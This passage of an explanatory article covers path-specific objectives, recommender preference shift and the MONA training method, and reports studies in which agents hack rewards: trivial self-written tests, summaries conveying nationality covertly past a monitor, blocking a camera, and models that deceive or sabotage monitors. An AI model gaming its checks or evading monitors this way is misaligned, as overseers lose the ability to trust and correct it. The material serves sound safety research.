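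Let the longsword cost $5 and the mace $20 (the prices are invented). A learned model could attribute purchases to the player's ranking or to their skill, and both versions fit the data perfectly:

| Situation | Occurs in the data | Prediction from ranking | Prediction from skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword opponent | Yes | $5 | $5 |
| Mace opponent | Yes | $20 | $20 |
| Mace opponent, original ranking | No | $5 | $20 |

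Holding the ranking fixed removes the agent's gain from the mace opponent only if the model uses ranking. If the model uses skill, the agent keeps arranging the manipulative match. Armstrong and Gorman suspect that learned models will generally use skill, because the skills that come from manipulative matches correlate with high spending.

More data might include a few of the missing players, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then base its approach to every player on that artist.

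Holtman responded by also holding skill at its original value. This stops the model from using skill as a stand-in, but the model could still predict purchases from the opponent's weapon. Each further variable the designer holds fixed also removes some legitimate ways of selling things. Holtman remarks that choosing opponents at random would be a less cumbersome way to weaken the agent's influence.

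Everitt replied that the lack of an incentive had never meant that a variable was safe from influence. The agent might still change it as a side effect, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. He and his co-authors had renamed the concept from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman answered that the danger is greater than side effects, since the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt agreed that there might be some subtleties there.

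Who is right depends on why players buy maces. If players buy maces because they have learned to use them, Everitt's answer is enough, because the money arrives by a permitted route and the inflated ranking is a side effect. A designer who dislikes this result should have marked skill as delicate too.

If players buy maces because they overrate them, the rejoinder is right. The true path-specific objective would give the mace match no advantage, and the agent chooses it only because the learned model has mistaken skill for the cause. The theorem about incentives still holds for a correct model, but this agent's model is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues treat the problem as one of stability. That fits the case where skill drives purchases, but it fits this case less well, because a better estimate would remove the agent's reason to choose the match.

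This failure is also easier to fix than a recanting witness. The opponent affects ranking and skill through separate arrows, so the right experiment would identify the effect. The standard formula requires positivity, meaning that every relevant value of the intermediate variable occurs under the candidate action, and here one value never does. The game's makers could create the missing cases by giving some players a mace tutorial along with honest statistics showing that the two weapons are equally strong. If those players then bought longswords, the model that relied on skill would be wrong, and the makers could retrain it.

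## Testing a trained agent for influence that remains

A path-specific objective removes what an agent gains by changing the delicate state, but the agent may still change it. In the version of the two-post recommender where users with unshifted opinions click on post B with probability 0.6, post B has a higher click probability than post A (0.5) even with opinions held fixed. The agent therefore shows B to everyone, and everyone's opinion shifts. Farquhar and colleagues worry about cases where this happens systematically because the content a user already finds most interesting is also the content that would radicalise them.

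Something similar may happen with chatbots. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 616 people, most of whom talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes. In one group, the researchers gave the model no stance to defend and didn't ask it to persuade anyone, but participants still moved towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. The experiment can't rule out that training had rewarded the model for changing people's views.

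Whether a path-specific agent is safe therefore depends on whether the delicate state is stable, and someone has to find that out by experiment.

### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built to study recommenders that change their own users (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, 2020). It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has a loyalty (the permitted variable), which determines how often its users turn up, and a list of preferences (the delicate state), which records their interest in each type of article.

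Each time the site shows a user an article, the user's interest in that type of article rises by 0.003, whether or not they liked it. The simulation then rescales the whole list of interests to a length of 1. Krueger and colleagues based the rise in interest on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe claims they have met before. If the user clicks, the recommender gets a reward of 1 and that user type's loyalty rises by 0.03.

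Training happens at two levels. In each of 20 copies of the environment, a small neural network learns from clicks which articles to show. Every 10 steps, a procedure called population-based training replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. The learning within each environment optimizes only for the present click, so it gives a network no incentive to change its users to get more clicks later. Population-based training does create that incentive, because a network whose users have already become predictable scores well and gets copied.

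Farquhar and colleagues therefore apply the path-specific objective to the score that decides which networks spread. They calculate it as if users' preferences had followed one of three baselines:

- Frozen state: preferences stay as they were at the start of training.
- Trusted policy: preferences develop as they would if the site showed articles at random.
- Drift rule: each user type's favourite kind of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

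Each method ran for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds, making 10 recommendations per step. Preference drift was the cosine distance between the starting and current preferences, which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them.

| Method | Preference drift | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | More than with any of the three baselines | Reference level | Reference level |
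| Trusted policy | Reduced, by marginally the most | About the same | Under 15% longer |
| Drift rule | Reduced | About the same | Under 15% longer |
| Frozen state | Reduced | About the same | Under 15% longer |
| Context swapping | Less at first, more eventually | Slow to improve, then higher | Not reported |
| Random articles | Some | No learning | None |

None of the methods noticeably changed how fast loyalty drifted, which is what the designers wanted, since they had permitted that route.

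### Why the drift continued

A smaller version has only two types of article. A user starts with preferences (0.8, 0.6), and the recommender always shows the first type because the user likes it better. Each showing raises the first number and the rescaling lowers the second, so the preferences move towards (1, 0), a cosine distance of 0.2 from the start. If the site shows both types equally often, the preferences move towards (0.71, 0.71), a distance of 0.01. To leave this user's preferences unchanged on average, the site would have to show the two types in a ratio of 4 to 3, matching the preferences, but a recommender that optimizes for clicks has no incentive to do that.

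The path-specific objective changes which networks spread, but each network still learns what its users like and shows them more of it, which is enough to narrow the users' tastes in this simulation.

Comparing the runs gives a rough breakdown of the drift. The incentive accounts for the difference in drift between the runs with no intervention and the path-specific runs. Accurate recommendations account for the difference between the path-specific runs and the runs with random articles. The drift in the random-article runs comes from users reacting to whatever they see. A path-specific objective can remove only the part due to the incentive.

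Unstable preferences are an assumption of the simulation, so its results aren't evidence about whether real preferences are stable. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context swapping, which moves each network to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a network makes its users more predictable, the next network placed with those users gets the benefit.

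Krueger and colleagues first tried this on small problems they call unit tests. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent trained only on immediate reward should defect, and with ordinary training it did. When they added population-based training, large populations often learned to cooperate, although the objective still counted only immediate reward. Context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly its original level, but with 10 agents and copying at every step, cooperation could still reach 20%.

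Context swapping did not work in the recommender simulation. The copies of the environment drift apart, so a network that has learned one group's tastes is soon serving another. Krueger and colleagues found that swapping had little effect on drift when combined with population-based training. In Farquhar and colleagues' runs, it slowed learning, which reduced drift early on. But networks exposed to more varied users eventually became more accurate, and the extra accuracy produced more drift. Each network also returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

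The unit tests are useful even to designers who never use context swapping. Designers can easily check whether a training method produces agents that pursue the intended objective by running it on a problem like the prisoner's dilemma and seeing whether the agents respond to an incentive that the objective leaves out.

### Impact incentives

The test for instrumental control incentives can't detect side effects, because it looks only at influence that helps the agent. Carey defines a second concept, the impact incentive, to cover both. Let π′ be a baseline policy, W(π) the value of the delicate variable under policy π, δ a measure of distance and c a threshold. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

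E[δ(W(π), W(π′))] > c.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the baseline is to show post A, and an opinion is 0 if unshifted and 1 if shifted. The best policy under the path-specific objective is to show post B, which puts every user's opinion at a distance of 1 from the baseline. The agent therefore has an impact incentive on opinion for any threshold below 1, but no control incentive.

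A diagram admits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. There doesn't need to be a path from W to the utility. Carey first proves that both conditions are necessary. If the decision doesn't affect W, every policy leaves W the same. If it doesn't affect utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at zero distance from itself. To prove that the conditions are sufficient, he builds a model in which W and the utility both copy the decision.

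Almost any useful agent that comes into contact with a delicate state meets this condition, so the graph rarely rules out an impact incentive, and the designer has to estimate the distance. As with control incentives, the impact incentive would disappear if a harmless third post scored as well as B, but training could still produce an agent that shows B.

Distance from the baseline can differ a lot from distance from the starting point. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist when a system shows him conspiracy content and returns to his earlier views when it stops. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracies when the designer freezes his preferences. A system scored on those preferences keeps showing him conspiracy content. A measure of drift like the one in the simulation would be zero because Bob hasn't changed since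 the start, but without the system he would have returned to his earlier views.

### Penalising the change itself

A designer who wants to limit side effects can subtract a penalty, maximising U − λδ(W(π), W(π′)), where δ is the distance between the user's state W under policies π and π′, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. Calculating δ requires knowing what the same user would be like under both policies. Carey points out that designers can instead compare the distribution of W across all users under each policy, which an experiment can measure. However, opposite changes may then cancel out. If half the users move from left to right and the other half from right to left, everyone has changed but the distribution is the same, so there is no penalty.

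Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, designed a penalty of this kind for recommenders. They don't try to say which changes are bad. They name a few "safe shifts" that they trust and penalise departures from them. One is no change from the user's initial preferences u₀. Another is the change the user would undergo with random recommendations, giving preferences uₜʳ at time t. If r(u) is the value of the item the user picks, judged by preferences u, and uₜ is the user's actual preferences, the recommender maximises the expected sum of

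r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜʳ),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. They tested this on simulated users whose behaviour was more predictable in some regions of preference space than in others. A "myopic" recommender considers only the present step, while a long-term one plans ahead using reinforcement learning.

| Value of the items users picked | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
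|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Judged by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Judged by preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender gets the most engagement by shifting users toward predictable preferences, but the value of what it gives them is slightly negative by their original standards. The unpenalised myopic recommender pushes users in the same direction, though less strongly, even though it doesn't plan for their future preferences. The same kind of side effect remained in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation. The penalised long-term recommender does best on the sum, as expected, because it was maximising that sum.

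Nobody can observe real users' preferences this directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. When they used this model for both training and scoring, it ranked the two long-term recommenders correctly but overestimated the worse one. It gave the unpenalised recommender a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, and the penalised one 15.15 when the true figure was 15.52. A designer relying on such a model could underestimate the harm from the more harmful recommender.

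Like any penalty on distance from a baseline, this one gives the recommender an incentive to keep users' preferences close to the safe ones. Krueger and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to change preferences than add one to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. The table compares the two approaches, assuming the penalty applies to any departure from initial preferences.

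| Case | Path-specific objective | Penalty on change |
|---|---|---|
| A post the user would have liked anyway leads them to a new hobby | Allows it | Discourages it |
| The user's favourite posts slowly radicalise them | Allows it | Discourages it |
| A small shift in opinion would bring a great many clicks | Gives no credit for those clicks | Allows it if the clicks outweigh the penalty |
| A friend changes the user's mind | Gives no reason to interfere | Rewards changing it back |

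### Running the test on people

To test whether a delicate state is stable under a particular agent, a designer can randomly assign users to an agent trained on the ordinary objective, one trained on the path-specific objective, or a simple baseline such as a chronological feed. A fourth group that doesn't use the product would show whether the baseline has effects of its own. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that a baseline always has such effects, because people form preferences partly through the tools they use and no design is neutral.

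The designer should use surveys rather than clicks to measure the delicate state before, during and after the trial, because users' clicks can change while their opinions stay the same. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) is a good model for the measurements. Its field experiment on 9,386 social media users recorded what they saw, what they did on the platform and how they answered several waves of political questions. One of its five ranking algorithms was meant only to increase knowledge of the news, but a similar algorithm had reduced polarisation in an earlier trial. This is a good reason to survey attitudes that nobody intends to change.

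The trial should include people who are new to the system. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of policy priorities and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they continued to follow them afterwards. A test that only switched the algorithm off for existing users would have made their opinions look stable. (The people who started on the chronological feed were a minority, 24%, and may not be typical.)

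The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identity, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. Farquhar and colleagues' guess that political beliefs are fairly stable therefore seems more accurate for party loyalty than for opinions on current issues, and a designer should test the two separately.

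A trial that finds no change needs evidence that it could have detected one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some users a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation and moved by 0.36, so the survey could detect a shift. The researchers also counted how often the subject came up, and 40% of the users with the stealth chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned it.

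With those precautions, the results can be read as follows:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The ordinary agent moves opinions, and the path-specific agent does no more than the baseline | The incentive caused most of the change, and there is no sign of instability in this use |
| The path-specific agent moves opinions less than the ordinary agent but more than the baseline | The state is probably unstable, and side effects remain |
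| Both agents move opinions equally, and more than the baseline | Either the change is all side effect, or the path-specific agent still has the incentive |
| The baseline moves opinions compared with not using the product | The state is unstable even under the baseline, which is a poor guide to how opinions would change naturally |
| Nothing moves opinions, including open persuasion | The trial was too weak to tell |

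When both agents move opinions equally, the designer can retrain the path-specific agent in a simulator where shifted opinions no longer bring extra clicks. If the retrained agent behaves differently, the original was probably still benefiting from the shifts, perhaps because its learned model had confused two variables, as with the longsword and the mace. If it behaves the same, the shifts are more likely a side effect.

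Farquhar and colleagues note that a single example can prove a state unstable, but no number of trials can prove it stable. A good result also applies only to the product as people used it during the trial. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, after five weeks only a third of the users with the stealthy chatbot had encountered its arguments. The researchers then added an economics story to users' daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and three weeks later the figure was 60%. The chatbot's instructions had not changed, so a designer who made similar changes to a home page would have reason to run the test again.

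## Applying the idea to language-model agents

A path-specific objective needs a variable to protect, which for a recommender could be the user's opinion. But a language-model agent works through a task by writing text and code and using software. It can influence its own evaluation in more ways than its designers are likely to list, and they can't mark a route on a diagram if they haven't thought of it. For example, the agent might write the tests that later check its code, or word a summary so that its reader makes a particular decision.

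*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a training method that deals with many such routes at once. Its first author, Sebastian Farquhar, also led the work on path-specific objectives. The method trains each of the agent's steps only on the reward for that step, plus a forecast by a human or model overseer of how useful the step will be later. A step gets no credit for the rewards that actually follow it, so the agent has no reason to use one step to set up an undeserved reward at a later one.

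Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. A hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps that earn a high reward only in combination, such as writing weak tests and then code that passes only those tests. Flattering a user in one reply is a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent.

### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state s picks the action a that maximises

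r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the steps that follow, and γ is the discount factor. Under MONA, the agent maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Without rᴬ, training would give the agent no reason to do preparatory work that pays off only later.

Both methods can use the same feedback. Suppose an agent writes tests and then code. It earns a small reward for the quality of its tests and a larger one for the share of them that its code passes. With invented numbers:

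| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Ordinary score for writing these tests | MONA score for writing these tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA ignores the next step and favours the thorough tests, but only by 0.01. The overseer has to rate the trivial tests slightly lower, but it doesn't need to understand how they inflate the later reward.

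Rating individual steps doesn't remove the incentive by itself. In process supervision, a common technique, developers rate each step but usually train the agent to maximise the sum of the ratings. Training can then still reinforce an early step because it leads to higher ratings later.

### The incentive theorem

In the influence diagrams for both methods, action aᵢ affects state sᵢ, which affects sᵢ₊₁, and so on to the final state s_T, and each state determines a reward. (A state has the same number as the action that leads to it.) When an ordinary agent chooses aᵢ, every reward from rᵢ onwards is a utility node. A MONA agent's only utility nodes are rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, which both depend on sᵢ. The action still affects the later states and rewards, but no arrow leads from them to either utility node.

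*MONA* proves in Theorem 3.1 that a MONA agent choosing aᵢ has a control incentive on sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has one on every state and reward from step i onward. The proof applies the graphical test for a single decision. An ordinary agent has a path aᵢ → sᵢ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ for every later step j, while a MONA agent has no path through a later state to anything it maximises.

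A path shows only that an incentive is possible, so the theorem's wording should be that agents *may* have the incentives it lists. The proof that agents lack certain incentives is valid, provided that the approval doesn't depend on what happens later.

With MONA, the designer avoids most of the work described in earlier sections: identifying a delicate state, choosing a baseline and estimating what would have happened under another action. A recanting witness can't arise, because no variable has to take two values.

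A drawback of MONA is that the agent loses credit for good long-term effects as well as bad ones, unless the overseer foresees them. MONA also does not protect the delicate state within a step. A MONA agent that chose between cat and panda posts one at a time would show cats, because the first panda post is less likely to get a click. But the two-post recommender would still show post B, which shifts the user's opinion and gets the click in the same step.

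### Writing tests and then code

The Google DeepMind researchers tried the method on two language-model tasks and one grid world. In both language-model tasks, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and ordinary training and MONA used identical rewards, differing only in whether the reward for the second step counted towards the first.

The coding task uses 1,149 small Python problems, 500 of them set aside for evaluation. The agent first writes ten tests, and another copy of Gemini rates whether each is valid and correct. This second copy is not told to rate how much of the problem the tests cover. The agent then writes code and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length.

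After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, the test used a list that was already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. Both agents had tried the trivial-test strategy during training, so MONA's success wasn't simply a result of its agent never finding that strategy.

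The setup was artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, the podcast host Filan asked why the MONA agent had any reason to avoid trivial tests, since they are correct. If trivial and thorough tests earned the same rating, the agent would have no reason to prefer thorough ones, much as the ice-cream agent had no reason not to push someone before going the long way. Lindner, one of the researchers, answered that the model rating the tests probably had some bias towards comprehensive ones, and that this was probably the main reason. The researchers had not run a version that rewarded only correctness.

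Lindner considers the biased rater realistic, since a human overseer would also find ten copies of one test odd. But the bias means MONA needed some help from the overseer in this experiment. MONA removed the reward for writing trivial tests, and the rater's bias then made thorough tests the better choice.

### Loan decisions

For the second task, the researchers generated loan applications and labelled each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" if not. They flipped 30% of the labels at random, then made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every other applicant English. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the label correctly 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it perfectly.

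The agent summarises an application, then makes a decision from the summary alone. A monitor, another copy of Gemini, penalises summaries that mention or hint at nationality. The decision earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, so the best possible average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although the monitor almost never objected to its summaries. To find out how it scored higher, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and left everything else the same, including the label. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The ordinary agent's summaries had been conveying nationality in a form the monitor didn't catch.

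In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned extra reward for referring to nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't mention nationality but conveyed it covertly. The researchers think Gemini tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The penalty therefore probably didn't teach the agent to hide the information, but it also didn't stop the agent from using it.

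A path-specific objective for this task would need a variable for what the summary reveals about nationality, and a prediction of what the agent would decide from the same summary with that information removed. MONA only has to withhold the decision's reward from the summary step.

It still rewards the decision step for using any information the summary contains. Filan suggested that a summary could accidentally carry a trace of nationality, and that the agent would then learn to use it when deciding. Lindner agreed that this might happen with stronger training, especially since nationality here is a single yes-or-no fact. This would be a side effect in the sense used earlier, because none of the reward for writing the summary would come from it.

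### A gridworld with a camera

In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent moves on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the designers intend the agent to deliver one box. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with one box can deliver both.

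The reward for a delivery arrives only at the end, so here the researchers added a separate approval score, based on how well an expert that delivers only one box could expect to do from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't bring such an expert any closer to finishing, so it earns no extra approval.

They then varied the horizon, the number of steps of future reward the agent could count before adding the approval. An agent with a one-step horizon, which is standard MONA, learned the intended behaviour. Agents began to block the camera once the horizon was long enough to include the payoff. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, hacking appeared only at longer horizons.

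The researchers also added random noise to the approval, to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. The horizon at which hacking began hardly changed, so the range of horizons that were both safe and useful shrank but didn't disappear. Lindner told Filan that this had surprised him. He said that random noise is a fairly benign kind of mistake, and that an overseer who consistently favoured the first steps of a hack would cause more trouble.

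In another run, the researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA training replaced the blocking with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to train an agent from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

Ordinary training produces a hack in all three tasks. The researchers had also built another task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could collude to keep prices low. Agents under ordinary training tried colluding but always ended up bidding honestly, as did agents trained with MONA, so the task couldn't show whether MONA helps.

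### When approval depends on outcomes

The theorem no longer applies if the overseer bases its approval on what actually happens after a step. The researchers demonstrated this in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen model (one that no longer learns) to make the loan decision. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

Basing approval on a frozen model's decision resembles decoupled approval, and it removes the agent's reason to coordinate with its own later decisions. But the agent learned to write summaries that did not explicitly mention nationality and still led the frozen model to use it. The approval had added a path to the diagram, from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the agent's utility.

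Another test helps explain why the agent could do this with a model that wasn't learning. The researchers took summaries from the ordinary agent at different stages of training and had a frozen model make decisions from them. Early in training, the frozen model scored nearly as well as the agent, so the hack required little adaptation by the model reading the summary. Later, the agent did much better than the frozen model because it had learned to read its own summaries.

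*MONA* ranks six ways of producing the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | The agent gets no credit for plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge the step |
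| Asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
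| Has the agent finish the task for real | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main language-model experiments used the second way. The frozen model, which stands in for the overseer, is an example of the fourth way.

Better foresight doesn't always make the approval safer. An overseer who has no idea that a step leads to a high reward won't approve of it for that reason, and one who understands the whole scheme will reject it. Filan argued that the danger comes from an overseer in between, who foresees the good result but not the objectionable way the agent will get it. For example, an agent might propose setting up a company, and the overseer might correctly predict large profits without realising that they depend on something shady. Lindner thought this case less likely than the other two, but agreed that designers have to avoid it when they choose an approval signal.

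### Learning the approval from data

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could calculate the approval exactly because they knew how to solve the task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing this calculation with an approval score learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability that a move came from a run with the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it came from a run with hacking. The approval score was the first probability minus the second.

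Heath compared these agents with the results that the MONA researchers had released from their own runs, which used the exact approval:

| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | Not reported |

The first two rows confirm what the released data contain, but they don't replicate the original runs, because Heath did not repeat the full training. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He also ran most configurations only once. With full training, the learned approval might produce a competent agent or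 one that hacks.

Heath's classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from. The original argument for MONA is that it should work even if the overseer can't recognise a hack, so a more demanding test would use an overseer who had never seen the camera trick.

### Single steps, persuasion and lost performance

In the coding task, the agent could also hack within a single step by writing code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary training than under MONA. The length penalty discouraged it because such code is long.

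The researchers argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch because a single step gives the agent fewer options and less chance to reach situations that people don't understand. How much easier depends on what the agent can do in one step. Lindner advises choosing the largest step in which the agent could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. That step will probably have to be shorter for more capable agents.

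The theorem also doesn't rule out an incentive for the agent to influence its approval for the current step. The agent could gain by making a poor action look promising, which may be easier if the overseer lets it explain its reasons first. It can't gain by gradually making the overseer easier to persuade at later steps, because approval at those steps doesn't count towards the current one.

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't maximise the total. The size of the gap depends on the overseer. Suppose the approval is the total reward that an expert could expect to earn from the next state onwards. At each step, the agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. That action is at least as good as the expert's own choice, so a standard result in reinforcement learning implies that the agent earns at least as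 much as the expert overall.

If the expert is optimal, the agent will be too, which *MONA* offers as proof that the method can in principle solve any task. But optimal here means optimal for the reward as written, and in Camera Dropbox the optimal policy blocks the camera. MONA avoided the hack there because the approval came from an expert who wouldn't have exploited a blocked camera.

The same reliance on the overseer could rule out brilliant plans. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a blunder, so an overseer might not have approved of it. Filan doubts this is the best example, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player.

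There is no general theorem that a shorter horizon is safer or a longer one more capable. Lindner described a counterexample in which one path gives successive rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good by itself, and then be close enough to the reward to finish the hack.

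### Goals the model already has

Theorem 3.1 is about what the training objective rewards, but a language model begins this training with habits and perhaps goals from earlier training, which the objective doesn't necessarily replace. Even a model trained only to predict the next word can write a coherent essay, so training one step at a time doesn't prevent behaviour that extends over many steps.

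The loan experiment contains two harmless examples of this. The agent avoided mentioning nationality even when mentioning it would have earned a reward. The MONA agent also wrote summaries informative enough for good decisions, although it earned no reward for doing so. Lindner attributes the informative summaries to the model's existing tendencies, helped by short applications and no limit on summary length.

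A harmful tendency could persist in the same way. Suppose a model already has the goal of weakening its monitoring and can do so through a series of steps that each look useful to the overseer. MONA would give it no extra reward for the plan as a whole, but each step would earn full approval, so nothing in training would discourage the plan. Filan and Lindner agree that the method mostly addresses bad behaviour that training rewards, called outer misalignment. It doesn't address inner misalignment, where a model has bad goals that its rewards never encouraged.

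The two problems can be connected. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the model o3, as training progressed, increasingly favoured what its grader rewarded over its instructions when the two conflicted. The report also cites Anthropic's finding that a model that learned to hack its rewards became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

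If these findings apply more widely, MONA could help indirectly, because a model that is never rewarded for a multi-step hack has fewer chances to learn that cheating works. But the model could still learn this from the single-step hacks that MONA doesn't prevent. It might then cheat over several steps, even though its training objective never rewarded it for doing so.

### Use by AI companies

*MONA* advises against training current systems this way. The paper's view in early 2025 was that developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking, and that the method would become worthwhile once they couldn't. It makes an exception where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor.

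Lindner told Filan that when developers train chatbots on human feedback, they typically optimise one response at a time, which is "kind of MONA already". MONA would differ more from ordinary training for an agent that works alone for a day. Developers might stop the agent after an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of grading only the finished work. Lindner expects this approval to be expensive, probably costing more than the method saves in computation.

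Google DeepMind (2025) presented MONA as part of its research on keeping the long-term planning of AI systems understandable to humans. The method still seemed to be at the research stage there a year later. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe it as an alternative strategy that their team explores, and say that most of the effort in that area goes into debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge. They also describe monitoring systems that the company has already built into agents it uses internally.

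The case for waiting has weakened since early 2025. Rogero reports that coding agents now often cheat in elaborate ways, and some try new methods when developers block the old ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, apparently to cheat on tests. Rogero's survey of remedies covers tests that are harder to exploit, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and telling models during training that cheating is acceptable, so that they don't learn to associate it with disobedience. It does not mention MONA.

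## Checking whether a particular act caused harm

Path-specific objectives and MONA both change what training rewards. A designer can instead keep the reward unchanged and check each of the agent's acts for harm, before or after the agent performs it. This requires a test for whether an act caused an outcome, a definition of harm, and a model of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

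### Actual causes

Courts often use the "but for" test to decide what caused an event. Under this test, faulty brakes caused a crash if the crash would not have happened with working brakes. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a formal definition of actual causes in 2001 that starts from this test and corrects its flaws. They revised the definition in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

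The modified definition applies to a structural causal model and one episode, in which each noise term has a definite value. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be an event. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: For some alternative value x′ and some set W of other variables, φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and every variable in W had kept its actual value.
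- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

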